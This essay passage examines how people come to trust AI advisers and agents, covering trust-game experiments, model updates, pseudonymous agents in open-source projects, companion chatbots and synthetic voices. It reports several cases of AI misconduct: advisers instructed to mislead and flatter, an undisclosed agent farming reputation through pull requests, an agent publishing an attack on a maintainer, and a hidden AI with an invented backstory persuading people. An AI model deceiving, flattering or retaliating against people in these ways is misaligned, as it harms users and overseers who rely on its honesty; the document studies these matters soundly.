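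Participants had probably formed a view of AI's reliability before the study. The researchers did not tell them whether the adviser was human, but 94% of those who had the AI recognised it as AI, and most had presumably used chatbots before. Someone who starts as if she had already seen four good outcomes would estimate reliability at 0.83. Four more good outcomes would raise that estimate only to 0.9, whereas four bad ones would lower it to 0.5. The AI's style may also have helped, since its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and used far more mathematics. Finally, participants earned nothing for correct answers, so they had little reason to resist the advice.

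These results are compatible with the trust games in which people sent less money to an AI than to a human. Believing an AI about physics mainly requires confidence in its ability, and much of what Jones and colleagues measured looks like reliance rather than trust. In the third experiment, some participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. A good record also made these hints more effective (25% against 6% with feedback), so people may just have learned that the source tended to be right.

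People also did not learn why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, they gave almost the same rating to the possibility that the unhelpful adviser had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to the possibility that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9), which was the true explanation. The difference matters because people can double-check an incompetent adviser on hard questions, but a hostile one may mislead them on any question.

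All of this happened in five short conversations in a single sitting. Months of use could have quite different effects.

### Labelled and hidden bots

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which a total of 975 people played a version of the trust game with money at stake. In each round, a "selector" with 10 points could send a question to two candidates, read their replies, and then either keep the points or give them to one candidate. The experimenters tripled any points given, and the chosen candidate decided how many of the 30 points to return. In most groups, half the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o.

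The bots were better partners than the humans, returning 19.1 points on average in the first experiment, compared with 11.4 from human candidates in the same groups, and keeping their promises more reliably. But selectors who did not know which candidates were bots chose a bot in 41% of rounds and a human in 45%. The bots' messages were two and a half times as long as the humans', so selectors could have told the two apart. Always choosing the candidate with the longer reply would have found a bot in 95% of the rounds that included one.

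Selectors mixed up the records of bots and humans. A generous return from a bot raised their expectations of humans, and a disappointing return from a human lowered their expectations of bots, so the bots' good conduct mostly benefited their human competitors. The conference version of *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, reports that in the last round analysed, selectors expected 13.7 points from human candidates, who returned only 9.7.

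In the second experiment, icons showed some selectors which candidates were bots. In the first two rounds, these selectors chose bots 36% of the time and humans 53%, even though they did not expect bots to return less. In the second half of the game, they chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%. A third experiment, with 18 rounds instead of 10, produced the same reversal. Late in that game, selectors without the icons also chose bots more often than humans, 50% to 41%, so people did eventually give hidden bots some credit. However, some of these selectors stopped investing altogether.

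In the long run, a label can help an AI that behaves well, because people can attribute good outcomes to the right source. But the bots in these experiments returned about two-thirds more than the humans did, so a system that only matched human behavior might never have overcome people's initial reluctance.

*Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025) found no such reluctance in a repeated trust game. Participants trusted the AI and the human about equally at the start, but later invested more in the AI. They were also more willing to keep investing in the AI after it had let them down, and adjusted their behaviour less after each bad outcome. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that trust in AI is more resilient. It could equally be a failure to learn, since people whose trust hardly responds to betrayal would also keep investing in a bad partner.

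### Whose record it is

The bots in the partner game had individual names and personalities, but selectors kept meeting new pairs of candidates and had little chance to judge any one candidate. They learned about bots in general instead. Generalizing worked because the same model was behind every name and the researchers did not let it learn during the game. In ordinary use, the system behind a name can change.

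Jones and colleagues ran into this problem when GPT-4.5 was no longer available for their fourth experiment and they replaced it with GPT-5. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered participants in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. When it had to defend a false answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5, and it never gave up its position, as GPT-4.5 had done in 4.6%. Someone who had learned to spot bad advice from GPT-4.5 might therefore have missed it from GPT-5.

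Copies of a model share its dispositions, so one copy's good conduct is better evidence about another copy than one employee's honesty is about a colleague's. But GPT-4.5 played both the helpful and the unhelpful adviser, and only its instructions differed. A track record therefore applies to a particular model with particular instructions, run by a particular operator, and may go out of date if any of these changes.

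Even modest doubt about whether an AI is still the same system weakens its track record considerably. Suppose that 99 good outcomes put an AI's reliability at 0.99, but there is a 10% chance that an update has turned it into effectively an unknown system, with a reliability of 0.5. Its expected reliability falls to about 0.94, the same as after 15 good outcomes.

### Cheap names

An actor can also change its name to get rid of a bad record. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed what happens when changing names is free. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. If only one player defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players.

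With c = 1 and t = 2, the condition for honesty given earlier is δ ≥ 1/2. This matches Friedman and Resnick's result that, if names are permanent, everyone can cooperate as long as no more than half the players leave each round. If players can change names freely, a player can cheat and come back as a newcomer. The others could threaten to stop cooperating for good after any defection, but then a single typing mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

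A sturdier solution is for established players to sometimes defect against newcomers, who must accept this until they have a record of their own. A cheat who starts again as a newcomer then loses more than the cheating gained. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better. If α is the share of players who leave each round, players earn about 1 − α/(2 − α) per round on average, compared with 1 under full cooperation. Distrust of newcomers therefore removes about 5% of the gains from cooperation if a tenth of the players leave each round, and about 11% if a fifth leave. Honest newcomers bear this loss along with returning cheats.

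An entry fee would also discourage cheats from coming back, but a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep out poor ones. Friedman and Resnick propose that a trusted intermediary give each person one certified name per community, without learning which name it is. This would be hard to apply to AI agents, because one operator can run any number of them. The certificate would probably have to go to the operator, who would then share one reputation with all the agents.

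### AI agents in open-source projects

Open-source software projects already face this problem. Their maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide whether to accept proposed code changes from people they have often never met. Contributors gain standing as maintainers accept their work. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reported that the developer Nolan Lawson received an email in February 2026 from an agent calling itself Kai Gritun. It presented itself as an autonomous AI, cited at least six accepted changes to the agent software OpenClaw, and was looking for other projects to contribute to.

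Apostol adds in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that the account opened more than 100 pull requests in two weeks. Well-known projects, including Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, accepted some of them. The agent had not disclosed that it was an AI, and it used the accepted work to seek paid jobs. Lawson's employer, the security company Socket, called this "reputation farming" and warned that it could be a first step toward attacks on important software. The accepted changes are evidence of ability, but someone planning such an attack would want the same record.

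After the plotting library Matplotlib refused another agent's code under the project's policy on AI, the agent published a post attacking a volunteer maintainer's reputation instead of building its own. The volunteer described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Larson (2026) noted in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* that the agent had apparently been running for no more than four days. It had almost no record to lose, and its operator came forward only later.

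Newcomers to open-source projects now seem to be treated worse until they build a reputation, much as Friedman and Resnick's model predicts. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes maintainers struggling with a flood of vague AI-written security reports. Afroz and colleagues analyzed 294 projects and estimate that the acceptance rate for one-time contributors has fallen by 18% relative to what they would otherwise have expected (cited in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 2026). That figure includes people who wrote their own code.

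Many projects have also adopted rules on AI. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) finds that most of these policies are fairly favorable to people using AI but that autonomous agents are still largely forbidden. The rules for the Python library Requests threaten a permanent ban for accounts that behave like bots, even if a human runs them. *You can contribute if you* (2026) counts 42 projects that prohibit AI altogether and raises the concern that AI may bypass the learning and trust-building through which contributors become maintainers.

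When projects accept AI-written code, the reputation that matters is often the submitter's. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) suggests that a contributor's reputation affects the acceptance of agent-written changes much as it does for human-written ones. Newcomers may be judged differently, though. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with experience of reviewing code, who said that when a newcomer submits AI-written work, they care more about how the newcomer takes part in the review, for instance by answering questions and explaining the change, than about profile reputation alone. They also wanted someone to take responsibility for the code afterwards. These are stated preferences, and busy reviewers may act differently, but they suggest that an agent cannot earn much trust just by getting many changes accepted.

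### Checking a record

An assessor should first set aside every dealing whose outcome the trustor never learned. Neither the AI's own report that a task went well nor the trustor's satisfaction at the time counts as feedback. To test whether people's trust responds to the record, the assessor can give some of them an adviser that makes known errors and see whether they stop following it. Asking people how reliable they find the adviser is not enough. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, people rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% adopted its final answer.

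For the dealings that remain, the assessor should estimate how much the AI or its operator could have gained by betraying the trustor, and compare the largest of these amounts with what they could gain in the decision ahead. A thousand correct restaurant bookings are good evidence that an agent can make bookings, but weak evidence about what it would do with a pension fund. Raising the stakes gradually limits the damage from a cheat who acts early, but doesn't stop one who waits for a larger prize. It also matters whether the AI could tell which dealings were minor, because it can only save its betrayal for a large prize if it can recognise one.

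Finally, the assessor needs a dated list of the model versions, instructions and operators used under the agent's name, and any change in who controls the account. Dealings from before a change are evidence about a similar system, and repeating a sample of the old tasks can show how similar it is to the current one. If nobody can establish who operates an agent, its record is much weaker evidence, because its operator could abandon the name after a betrayal and start again under another.

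## Shared background and closeness built over weeks

A good track record suggests that an adviser is competent and honest, but it is weak evidence that the adviser cares what happens to the person they advise. People usually come to believe this about each other by becoming close. Close friends confide in each other and help when nobody would blame them for refusing, so closeness is one of the main sources of relationship capital.

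### How people become close

Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher, found that two acquaintances need about 50 hours together to become casual friends, about 90 to become friends and more than 200 to become close friends (University of Kansas, *How to make friends?*, 2018). A common background can give them a head start. Two people from the same town have something to talk about when they meet, and each can ask mutual acquaintances about the other.

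People also tend to like those who resemble them. Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008), in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?*, pooled 313 studies and found that attraction correlated at 0.47 with actual similarity and 0.39 with perceived similarity (the maximum is 1). Actual similarity mattered less once people had interacted, and in ongoing relationships perceived similarity mattered more. PsyPost's *Similarity in long‑term romantic couples probably matters less than we think* reports only a modest, inconsistent link between similarity and how well couples' relationships go. The role of perceived similarity may favour an AI, which can seem similar to almost anyone by adopting their tastes and way of talking.

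Much of the remaining closeness comes from disclosure. *The Imitation of Intimacy* (Masterson, Ye and colleagues, 2026) summarises the intimacy process model, in which one person reveals something personal, the other responds, and the first judges whether the response shows understanding and care. If it does, the first person reveals more. Short experiments that Dolan (2026) describes in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* suggest that this process also works with a warm chatbot.

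An AI can take part in some of this honestly, but it would have to imitate or invent the rest.

| Source of closeness | What an AI can have | What it can only imitate or invent |
|---|---|---|
| Common origins | Training on text by people from the user's background | A home town, school or family |
| Similarity | The user's language and knowledge of her interests | Tastes copied from the user |
| Shared events | A record of past conversations | Having been present at anything else |
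| Mutual disclosure | True facts about its own design and limits | Childhood memories and private worries |

A record of past conversations is a real shared history, but a limited one. If a woman tells a chatbot about her father's funeral, it can ask a month later how her mother is coping. Her brother lost his father too, and he was at the funeral. He remembers things she never mentioned and can tell her if she has misremembered the eulogy. The chatbot has only her account, often in the form of a summary that software adds to its instructions before the next conversation.

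### Changing a model's warmth from the inside

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how far a model's manner alone can make people attached to it. They called a model relationship-seeking if it expressed a personality, joked, simulated emotions, claimed lived experience, gradually disclosed more about itself and showed interest in building a relationship.

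When a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers took nearly 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one, and used them to train a steering vector. This is a list of numbers, v, that makes the first kind of reply more likely when added to the activations and the second kind more likely when subtracted. During conversations, they replaced the activations h at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, with

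h + λv

where λ is the dose. The model was warmest at λ = 1 and coldest at λ = −1, and it behaved as usual at 0. The trial also used the settings 0.5 and −0.5.

Users can override a written instruction to be friendly more easily than they can override steering, though an instruction is simpler to use. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different style, models given only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

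Steering also affected the model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell people what they want to hear. As the researchers raised λ from −1.5 to 1.5, a wider range than in the trial, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%. Participants with a warmer model therefore probably had a more agreeable one too, which may account for some of their attachment.

### Four weeks of conversations

A trial in spring 2025 enrolled 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census by age, gender and race. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly chose each person's dose and subject (personal matters or UK policy), and whether the model would receive summaries of earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one session and answered further questions a month later.

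The table compares the two relationship-seeking doses with the two relationship-avoiding ones. All the ratings are out of 100.

| Rating | Difference in favour of relationship-seeking | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (could be chance) | No clear change in the gap |
| "Understands me" and similar items | 10.3 | Fell at every dose, faster at warmer ones |
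| Sad that the week's conversations are over | 6.0 | Rose at every dose, faster at warmer ones |
| More like a friend than a tool | 14.5 | No clear change after the first week |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 | Compared with answers before the trial |

People gradually tired of the warm models and came to find the cold ones more engaging. They felt less understood over time, but grew sadder about the conversations ending. Much of that increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose access, so some of it may have been regret at the end of a pleasant routine they were paid for.

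A warmth dose of 0.5 had the strongest effects on engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship, while the warmest setting put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the dose that produced the most attachment.

The researchers also tested behaviour by telling participants that the servers would be shut down and letting them leave at once or stay to say goodbye, which took time but earned no extra pay. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the longer or shorter study, and relationship-seeking models did not receive significantly more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding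 ones. The coldest model received a surprising number of goodbyes, and 16% of the people who said goodbye to it felt worse afterwards.

Kirk and colleagues then estimated how each person's liking and wanting had changed. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the AI, and wanting by how sad they were when the week's conversations ended. Both increased for 45.2% of participants and both decreased for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more but wanted it less. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern. But the classification ignores the size of each change, so the 23.0% includes people whose feelings hardly changed.

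Warmth made people feel slightly better immediately after a conversation, but this effect faded over the month. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or on loneliness and social connection. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had only one session, so the personal conversations probably didn't harm them.

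The daily conversations added up to three and a half hours at most, a small fraction of the 50 hours Hall found it takes to form a casual friendship. Attachment to an AI may form unusually fast, or it may be shallower than the same ratings would imply between people. The trial cannot show which, because it had no comparison group that spent the month talking to a human.

### What memory adds

Remembering conversations did little to bring people closer to the AI in the four-week trial, which suggests that it does not work like sharing a life. Participants noticed the memory, rating how well the AI remembered them at 84 out of 100 with it and 33 when the AI started afresh each day. But memory had no detectable effect on how much they liked the AI or on their wellbeing, and it made the AI seem only three points more like a friend. Relationship-seeking models seemed more personalised even to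 people whose model had no memory, so a warm manner can give the impression of being known.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources of personal knowledge about a chatbot's users. Over five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships with other people. For one group, the chatbot had a summary of the participant's answers to a long questionnaire about their life and personality. For another, it had a summary of what the participant had said on earlier days, and for the third it had neither.

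Closeness increased by about 0.15 points a day in all three groups, and the averages were almost identical, at 4.22 with the questionnaire, 4.18 with memory and 4.16 with neither. Repeated contact seems to have mattered more than whether the chatbot had information about the participant. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell how much closeness would have grown with a human adviser.

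Memory may have had subtler effects. People whose chatbot remembered them revealed personal details at a rate that grew faster over time, although they did not report disclosing more. In a separate task after the last session, they also accepted more of an AI's plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. Both findings come from exploratory analyses that the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, so they could easily be due to chance.

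People were initially less willing to take advice from either personalised chatbot. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so the cause was probably its instructions to personalise replies. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group.

Some of the closeness people feel with an AI may not depend on which AI it is. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, participants' perceptions of the chatbot began to resemble those of their own companions. Few people would see a new acquaintance much as they see an old friend after three meetings. If users transfer their view of one companion to the next this readily, a long relationship gives an AI little advantage over a new chatbot.

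### A week with an undisclosed AI

Participants in those experiments knew they were talking to an AI. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied frauds in which criminals build a friendship or romance before asking for money. They told 22 people, mostly from a university, that they would text two partners for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. They did not disclose that one partner was a human and the other an AI. Both partners had invented life stories, so a false background alone cannot explain the difference in results.

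Participants reported more trust in the AI than in the human partner on a score that combined three questionnaires. The difference was clearest for emotional trust, while the difference in how reliable the partners seemed could have been due to chance. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% (about ten people) and the human persuaded 18% (about four).

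Six people are too few for a firm conclusion. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, so some participants may have preferred the productivity app itself. Participants sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI, so they had much more contact with it, and a dedicated human partner might have kept up better. The experiment still makes it plausible that an undisclosed AI can gain emotional trust within a week and get small favours in return. It gives little idea of whether the AI would have an advantage in a bigger sample, or how large that advantage would be, and installing an app is far less risky than handing over savings.

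The invented background seems to have helped. One participant briefly suspected that the partner was an AI, but the story of a software developer who worked from home and missed his parents won the participant over. An AI cannot honestly win trust that way when people know it is an AI.

### People who already have AI companions

Researchers have also surveyed people who chose an AI companion and kept using it. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, asked 101 users of Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or romantic partner, to rate their relationships. The users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not closer than to a close family member. The researchers recruited them from Reddit groups about Replika, where the most devoted users are likely to gather. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*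 (2026) describes a similar study in which users of ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, ranked it below every human relationship.

Masterson and colleagues surveyed 150 Americans, of whom 50 had an AI companion, 50 had a long-distance partner and 50 had a partner they saw in person. Intimacy averaged 5.70 out of 7 with the AI, compared with 6.16 and 6.18 in the two groups with human partners. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. But the researchers included people in the AI group only if they described the relationship as intimate, so the survey shows how close such relationships can become but doesn't measure how often that happens.

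These relationships also depend on the company that makes the companion. In February 2023, Replika's maker removed the companions' ability to engage in erotic role play, and companions that had responded in kind to users' advances began to change the subject. De Freitas and colleagues found signs of mourning and worse mental health in users' posts after the update. Those users had always been vulnerable to the company's decisions, even if they thought they were trusting only the companion.

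### Comfort or trust

Someone can feel close to a chatbot because nothing seems at risk. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, collected diaries from 24 people who often used AI for emotional support, then interviewed them. Seventeen valued the AI partly because it would not judge them or pass on what they said. Twenty-one stressed their control over the conversation, and one said she did "not 100% trust" the responses. Several compared AI with friends and family, whom they did not want to burden.

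People who confide in an AI because they feel safe from everyone are showing comfort rather than trust. This would also explain why participants in the four-week trial rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average, while their other ratings of attachment averaged between 42 and 50. The safety may be partly imaginary, since companies can store conversations. In the survey by Masterson and colleagues, people with AI companions often cited privacy as an advantage, but none mentioned that the companies collect data.

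The objection does not apply to everyone. Eleven of the people Volpato and colleagues interviewed described growing habit or emotional closeness, and one said that some versions of the chatbot Claude seemed to care about people. A user who confides in an AI because it seems to care does trust it, but researchers cannot tell from an answer about closeness whether a user has that trust or just likes having a private place to type.

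Relationship capital depends on people giving something back, and it is also unclear how far they feel moved to do this with an AI. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment with 296 first-semester students. Some texted another student every day for two weeks, some texted a supportive chatbot, and others wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it.

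### When closeness goes wrong

Wanting an AI more while liking it less is a warning sign, and a single satisfaction score would not show it. An assessor should ask users every week how much they like the AI and, separately, how much they want to talk to it, and should keep asking for a few weeks after access ends. Sadness on the last day is normal, but a craving that continues after the user stops enjoying the conversations is more worrying.

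Dependence on an AI may show up in a person's other relationships before it shows in their feelings about the AI. Over five days in the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, people became less comfortable asking others for advice if their chatbot either had memory or had no personal information about them. People whose chatbot had the questionnaire summary did not become less comfortable, and it is unclear why.

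Longer studies point in a similar direction. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with fictional characters and other personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent somewhat less time with people in person, and people with less in-person contact reported lower wellbeing. Because the researchers measured current chatbot use and in-person contact at the same time, loneliness could have led people to use the chatbots. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) avoided this problem by running an experiment. People assigned to give up AI chatbots for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who kept using them, and the gap in social contact between the two groups widened over that time.

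A user may also grow close to an AI without ever taking a risk on it. She may rate her companion as closer than her friends for a year and still check everything it tells her, keep it away from her money and tell it nothing that could embarrass her. To detect this, an assessor can list what she entrusts to the AI at the start and again some weeks later, noting what she thinks she could lose with each item. If her closeness ratings rise but the list stays the same, she has probably come to enjoy the AI's company without trusting it more. Her ordinary use is better evidence than her conduct in a trial, because people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations, as Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements*.

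## Voice and video in place of meeting face to face

Most of the conversations described so far took place in writing. People who are about to lend money or hire someone usually want more than written messages, and often ask to meet. An AI can't attend a meeting as a person does, but it can speak in a synthetic voice, appear on a video call as an animated face (an avatar) or control a robot. These might give it more social presence, an idea that, according to *Relational intelligence in AI chatbots*, researchers first applied to contact between humans.

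### What a meeting adds

In a meeting, people can notice cues that are hard to control, such as blushing or a shaky voice. A synthetic voice can shake too, but software generates the shake along with the words, so it doesn't reveal nervousness the speaker is trying to hide. The same is true of an avatar's face or a robot's gestures.

People who meet also give each other their attention. Someone sitting across a table can't easily answer email without the other person noticing. An AI can respond to everything a user says, and an avatar can hold her gaze, but the AI doesn't have to give up anything else to do this. She may enjoy the attention, but it is poor evidence that she matters to the AI.

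Attending a meeting requires time and often travel, which suggests that a visitor takes the matter seriously. A call from an AI requires very little from its operator. A robot is expensive to buy, but its owner can send it to one meeting after another.

A visitor also has a body that people can recognise and find again. If he cheats his host, she can describe him to the police, who may arrest him. A voice or an avatar has no body. A robot does, but seizing it would hurt only its owner, so the victim still has to identify the owner.

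Finally, meetings leave room for informal time, such as a walk to lunch, which is probably the easiest part to provide remotely. In one experiment, strangers who got acquainted by text chat later trusted each other nearly as much as strangers who had met in person. An AI can make small talk by text, voice or video, though it has no personal life to talk about.

### How much the channel matters between people

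In *Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development*, Bos, Olson and colleagues (2002) had 66 groups of three strangers play an investment game for money. In each of 30 rounds, every player divided 30 tokens between a private investment, which doubled them, and a group investment, which tripled them and split the result equally. If all three put everything into the group, each received 90 tokens. If one player put everything into the private investment instead, that player received 120 and the others received 60 each. After every fifth round, the groups could talk face to face, by video, by phone or by text chat.

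Groups that used text earned significantly less than the others. Groups that met in person cooperated well from their first discussion. Video and phone groups eventually did about as well, but they took longer, and their cooperation broke down more between discussions. Bos and colleagues call this delayed and fragile trust. Video was no better than the phone, even though the researchers had placed the cameras to allow eye contact and used cheap conference phones. For these players, mostly students with only a few dollars at stake, hearing a voice seems to have mattered more than seeing a face.

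The channel also affects whether people agree to help. Roghanizad and Bohns (2016), in *Ask in Person*, had students ask strangers on campus to fill in a questionnaire. In a second study, people who had already agreed to answer a questionnaire for $1 were asked to edit a document for free. LSE Business Review's *People are more likely to promise to help you if you ask* (2016) describes an experiment by Julian Conrads and Tommaso Reggiani, in which a research assistant asked students to promise to take a short online survey within 24 hours. The table gives the share who agreed.

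| Request | In person | Phone | Text chat | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a questionnaire | 72% | – | – | 2% |
| Edit a document for free | 78% | – | – | 35% |
| Promise to take a survey | 88% | 85% | 78% | 67% in the laboratory, 53% at home |

The 2% figure probably includes many people who never opened the email. The 35% figure avoids that problem, but it comes from only 44 people, whose answers the researchers resampled to simulate a larger group. In that study, people asked in person reported more trust in the requester and more empathy. They also said that refusing would feel more awkward, so not everyone who agreed did so out of trust. Conrads and Reggiani found that only 36% to 51% of students kept their promise, with no significant difference between channels.

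How people make a request evidently matters even between friends. *Ask for help face-to-face, not via phone or email* (Reynolds, 2022) describes a later pair of studies by the same two researchers, in which people asked friends to proofread half a page. More friends agreed when asked in person than by video call, phone call or recorded message, and calls worked better than email. The National Association of Realtors puts the advantage of asking in person at 67% over calls. The research involved 490 people asking and 1,490 responding (Carrier Management, 2021).

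These results also affect how to interpret comparisons between AI and human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI shifted attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than 19 professional canvassers did, although the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. But the canvassers had to type, so they lost whatever advantage they normally get from talking to people at their doors.

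### Whether people can recognise a synthetic voice or face

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people. They played pairs of recordings to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking. The median listener said yes every time for two real recordings of one person, 83% of the time for a real recording and a clone, and 11% of the time for two people with similar voices. Another 300 listeners heard single recordings and judged whether each was real. They recognised 61% of the clones as AI-generated and 67% of the real voices as real, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

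Tang and Groh (2026) ran a larger test in *VIPBench*, with 1,290 listeners and excerpts from celebrity interviews and podcasts. Listeners matched a clone to a real recording of the same person 59% of the time, not far below the 69% for two separate real recordings of that person. In 78% of the trials, listeners did not identify the celebrity. People recognise familiar voices better, so a clone of a close colleague might be less convincing.

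Holding a conversation is harder for an AI than reading out a sentence in a cloned voice. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking to nine voice systems, including GPT-4o, for 20 to 60 seconds in *Human or Machine?*. The 397 other people who listened to the recordings took the systems for human 7% to 31% of the time. They recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems were close to human level at remembering what had been said and responding logically. Their rhythm, emphasis and emotional expression were much less convincing, and they rarely hesitated or audibly took a breath.

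These were 2025 systems, and newer ones may well do better. The judges also knew that some speakers were machines, unlike a restaurant worker answering a booking call from Google's Duplex.

Video avatars are still somewhat easier to recognise, at least side by side with real recordings. In *Avatar V* (2026), people who saw an AI-generated video and a real recording together picked out the real one 77.8% of the time, though in 61.1% of cases at least one of three viewers chose wrongly. Someone on a video call has no real recording to compare with, which makes an avatar harder to spot. But generating a convincing face live is harder than generating a finished clip, so this result doesn't show how often people would recognise an avatar on a call.

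### Whether a voice or a face raises trust

Voices that sound more human do not necessarily sound more trustworthy. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), listeners rated how trustworthy voices sounded before learning that some were artificial. AI voices that did not copy a specific person scored 57.9 out of 100, compared with 53.8 for real voices. Yet listeners later judged these AI voices to be human only 41% of the time, compared with 81% for the real ones. Voice clones passed for human about as often as real voices, but listeners did not find them significantly more trustworthy than real voices.

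First impressions of a voice from a single sentence can depend on things unrelated to honesty. Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, found that people put more trust in voices that resembled their own. An AI system that can adopt almost any voice could have this advantage with every listener.

Experiments with full conversations give little sign that a voice or a face makes people trust an AI more. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainability with one of four speaking avatars, to type to a chatbot, or to have no conversation. People then chose between pictures of products with more or less packaging. Those who had talked to an avatar of an ordinary-looking woman picked, on average, 0.4 more low-packaging products out of four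 than those who had used the chatbot. But they rated the avatar's trustworthiness at 4.62 out of 7, almost the same as the chatbot's 4.57. None of the conversations made people significantly more willing to donate part of a bonus to a climate cause.

So the avatar changed a choice that required people to give up nothing, but apparently didn't increase trust. A beluga whale avatar received the highest trust rating, 5.25. However, the whale also argued differently from the woman, so its appearance may not explain the rating.

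Other comparisons are smaller and mostly favour the simpler interface. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), people rated their trust at 7.5 out of 10 with voice alone and 7.05 with a virtual human added, a small gap given how much the ratings varied. *Botson* (2026) compared a robot with a voice-only assistant running on the same model. On average, people trusted the two about equally to give correct answers but found the voice-only assistant more helpful, partly because it sounded more natural. *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025) tested a medical avatar and found that the written answer on the screen contributed most to trust, while the avatar's hospital uniform seemed to contribute least.

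*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas et al., 2026) reviewed 33 studies and found only two that focused on this kind of comparison. Both favoured text, which participants found easier to take in, but the two studies averaged 18 participants and shared four authors. Twenty-four of the 33 studies measured trust only by asking people about it.

A lifelike appearance can put people off. *How Users Perceive and Respond to Digital Humans* cites evidence that some combinations of realism and movement make avatars eerie and less trustworthy. *Talking Surveys* (2025) cites a study in which humanlike agents encouraged people to talk about themselves but discouraged them from sharing sensitive health information. Perhaps people confide in chatbots partly because they don't expect to be judged, and seeing a face may make them worry about that again.

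It is unclear why a voice helps between people but seems to add little with an AI. People may realise that a synthetic voice reveals nothing about the speaker's intentions, or the voices tested so far may have been awkward to talk to. If awkwardness is the reason, the gap should close as synthetic voices improve.

### The Arup fraud

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but a video call with convincing fakes of the officer and several colleagues was reassuring enough that the employee transferred about $25 million to the fraudsters.

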